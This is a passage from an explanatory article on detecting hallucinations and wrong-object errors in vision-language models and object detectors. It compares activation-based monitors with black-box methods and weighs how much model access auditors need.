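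Position was less informative for some newer models, with an AUROC of 0.739 for Qwen3VL-8B and 0.722 for Gemma-4-E4B. The outputs also contained information that the internal methods did not capture. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding the two word-probability scores to a combination of position and all five internal methods raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.66 to 0.71.

None of those internal methods learned from labelled hallucinations. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, trained a monitor that did, and then replaced some of its inputs with random noise to see which ones mattered. The labels were the same each time:

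| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and word probabilities | 0.828 |
| Attention and word probabilities | 0.921 |
| All of these | 0.935 |

Here attention adds more than 0.1 with the labels held constant, which is stronger evidence that internal access helps than anything in the TRIM or KGFP studies. But the version without attention lacked information about which object each word named, so it didn't use the full output either.

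The advantage also depended on familiar conditions. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested the monitor on hallucinated objects that appeared unusually early and real objects that appeared unusually late, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 90% on ordinary descriptions.

Trained monitors can also fail on cases missing from their training labels. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, tested phrases such as "a bench for people to sit on", which mentions people without saying that any are present. Monitors trained without such examples wrongly flagged 56% of these mentions on average, while untrained ones flagged 31%.

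### Models that write boxes as text

Some vision-language models can take a phrase such as "the man on the left" and write the coordinates of a box around that object. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to find the wrong boxes from six such models. A probe trained on the activations for 2,000 labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.819 across the models, compared with 0.612 to 0.665 for the probability of the written coordinates.

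Labels were not the main reason for that gap. The researchers' own monitor, SPRED, reads activations and scored 0.781 to 0.812 without learning from correct boxes, though they did use labels to choose one fixed weight. Part of SPRED predicts the box from the model's activations just before the model writes the coordinates. If the model then writes a box somewhere else, it may have picked the wrong object.

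They also compared SPRED with a method that needs no activations. It asks the model for the same box seven more times, using altered images or new samples, and checks whether the box moves. SPRED's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.08 higher for two models and not detectably different for the other two. Depending on the model, 21% to 48% of wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place in all seven repeats, so repeating the query couldn't reveal that they were wrong.

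One result weakens the case for reading the activations of the model under test. Cui and colleagues replaced the disagreement between a model's predicted and written boxes with the average disagreement from the five other models on the same image. This helped about as much in predicting wrong-object errors, so most of the signal came from how confusing the image was. Someone without access to the model's activations could get that part by running public models on the same image. Some of the signal was specific to the model. When one model was right and another had chosen the wrong object, the disagreement identified the one at fault 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

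### The costs of access

Activations are cheap to use once an engineer can reach them, because the detector has already calculated them. TRIM summarises them in under a millisecond on a graphics processor, and its classifier then takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary one. KGFP costs much more because it has to run DINO as well as YOLOv8. Other costs depend on what a monitor reads:

| What the monitor reads | What the supplier must provide | Extra computation | After the detector changes |
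|---|---|---|---|
| Final boxes | Nothing extra | Very little | It still runs, but someone should recheck its accuracy |
| Boxes from altered copies | Permission to submit images | Several more detector runs | It still runs, but someone should recheck its accuracy |
| The image, through a second network | Nothing extra | One more network | Relabel the failures and retrain |
| Activations | Access to the network's layers | Very little | Relabel the failures and retrain, perhaps with different layers |

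Relabelling doesn't require new annotations if the engineers have kept their old labelled images. They can run the new detector on those images and compare its boxes with the same ground truth. *MetaErr* (2026) uses this approach, training a second network from a model's mistakes on labelled examples without using the model's internals.

An activation monitor also has to suit a particular network. In TRIM, one early block of CenterPoint gave an AUROC of 0.694, while a later part gave 0.637, and adding the later part to the best combination made the results worse. Yatbaz and colleagues tested only one detector on one dataset, so the best layers may differ for other detectors or datasets. Training can also give inconsistent results. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained the same monitor for an image classifier with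 three different random seeds and got AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962. An engineer would need labelled failures to tell whether a training run had produced a good monitor.

### How much access do auditors need?

In a related dispute about AI audits, Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can attack a system more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Information about the system's training and deployment also helps them design better tests.

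Later that year, Cen and Alur defended black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They call it the minimum that auditors should get, because it balances concerns about trade secrets, private data, standardisation and efficiency. They also propose a way to decide when auditors need more, so their position is closer to the earlier paper's than the two papers' slogans suggest.

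The case for black-box access is strong for detectors. An auditor with representative labelled images can count misses and hallucinations directly, and access to the weights wouldn't make those counts more accurate. The auditor can also use the same images to compare products from different suppliers.

Casper and colleagues' argument applies better to explaining failures and finding rare ones. With only the final boxes, an auditor can't tell which of the five internal causes produced a miss, but the candidate boxes and their scores would be enough. Gradients can also help an auditor search for unusual inputs that make a detector fail. Information about the training data may be even more useful. If an auditor learns from a supplier's records that the detector never trained on images taken at night, they know to test those first. Fine-tuning seems less important, since auditors mainly use it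 to bring out abilities that a general-purpose model normally hides, and most detectors only look for a fixed list of objects.

An activation monitor needs more access than an audit does. A supplier could let auditors examine a network on its own premises for a week, but a monitor in a car needs the activations from every frame for as long as the car is in use.
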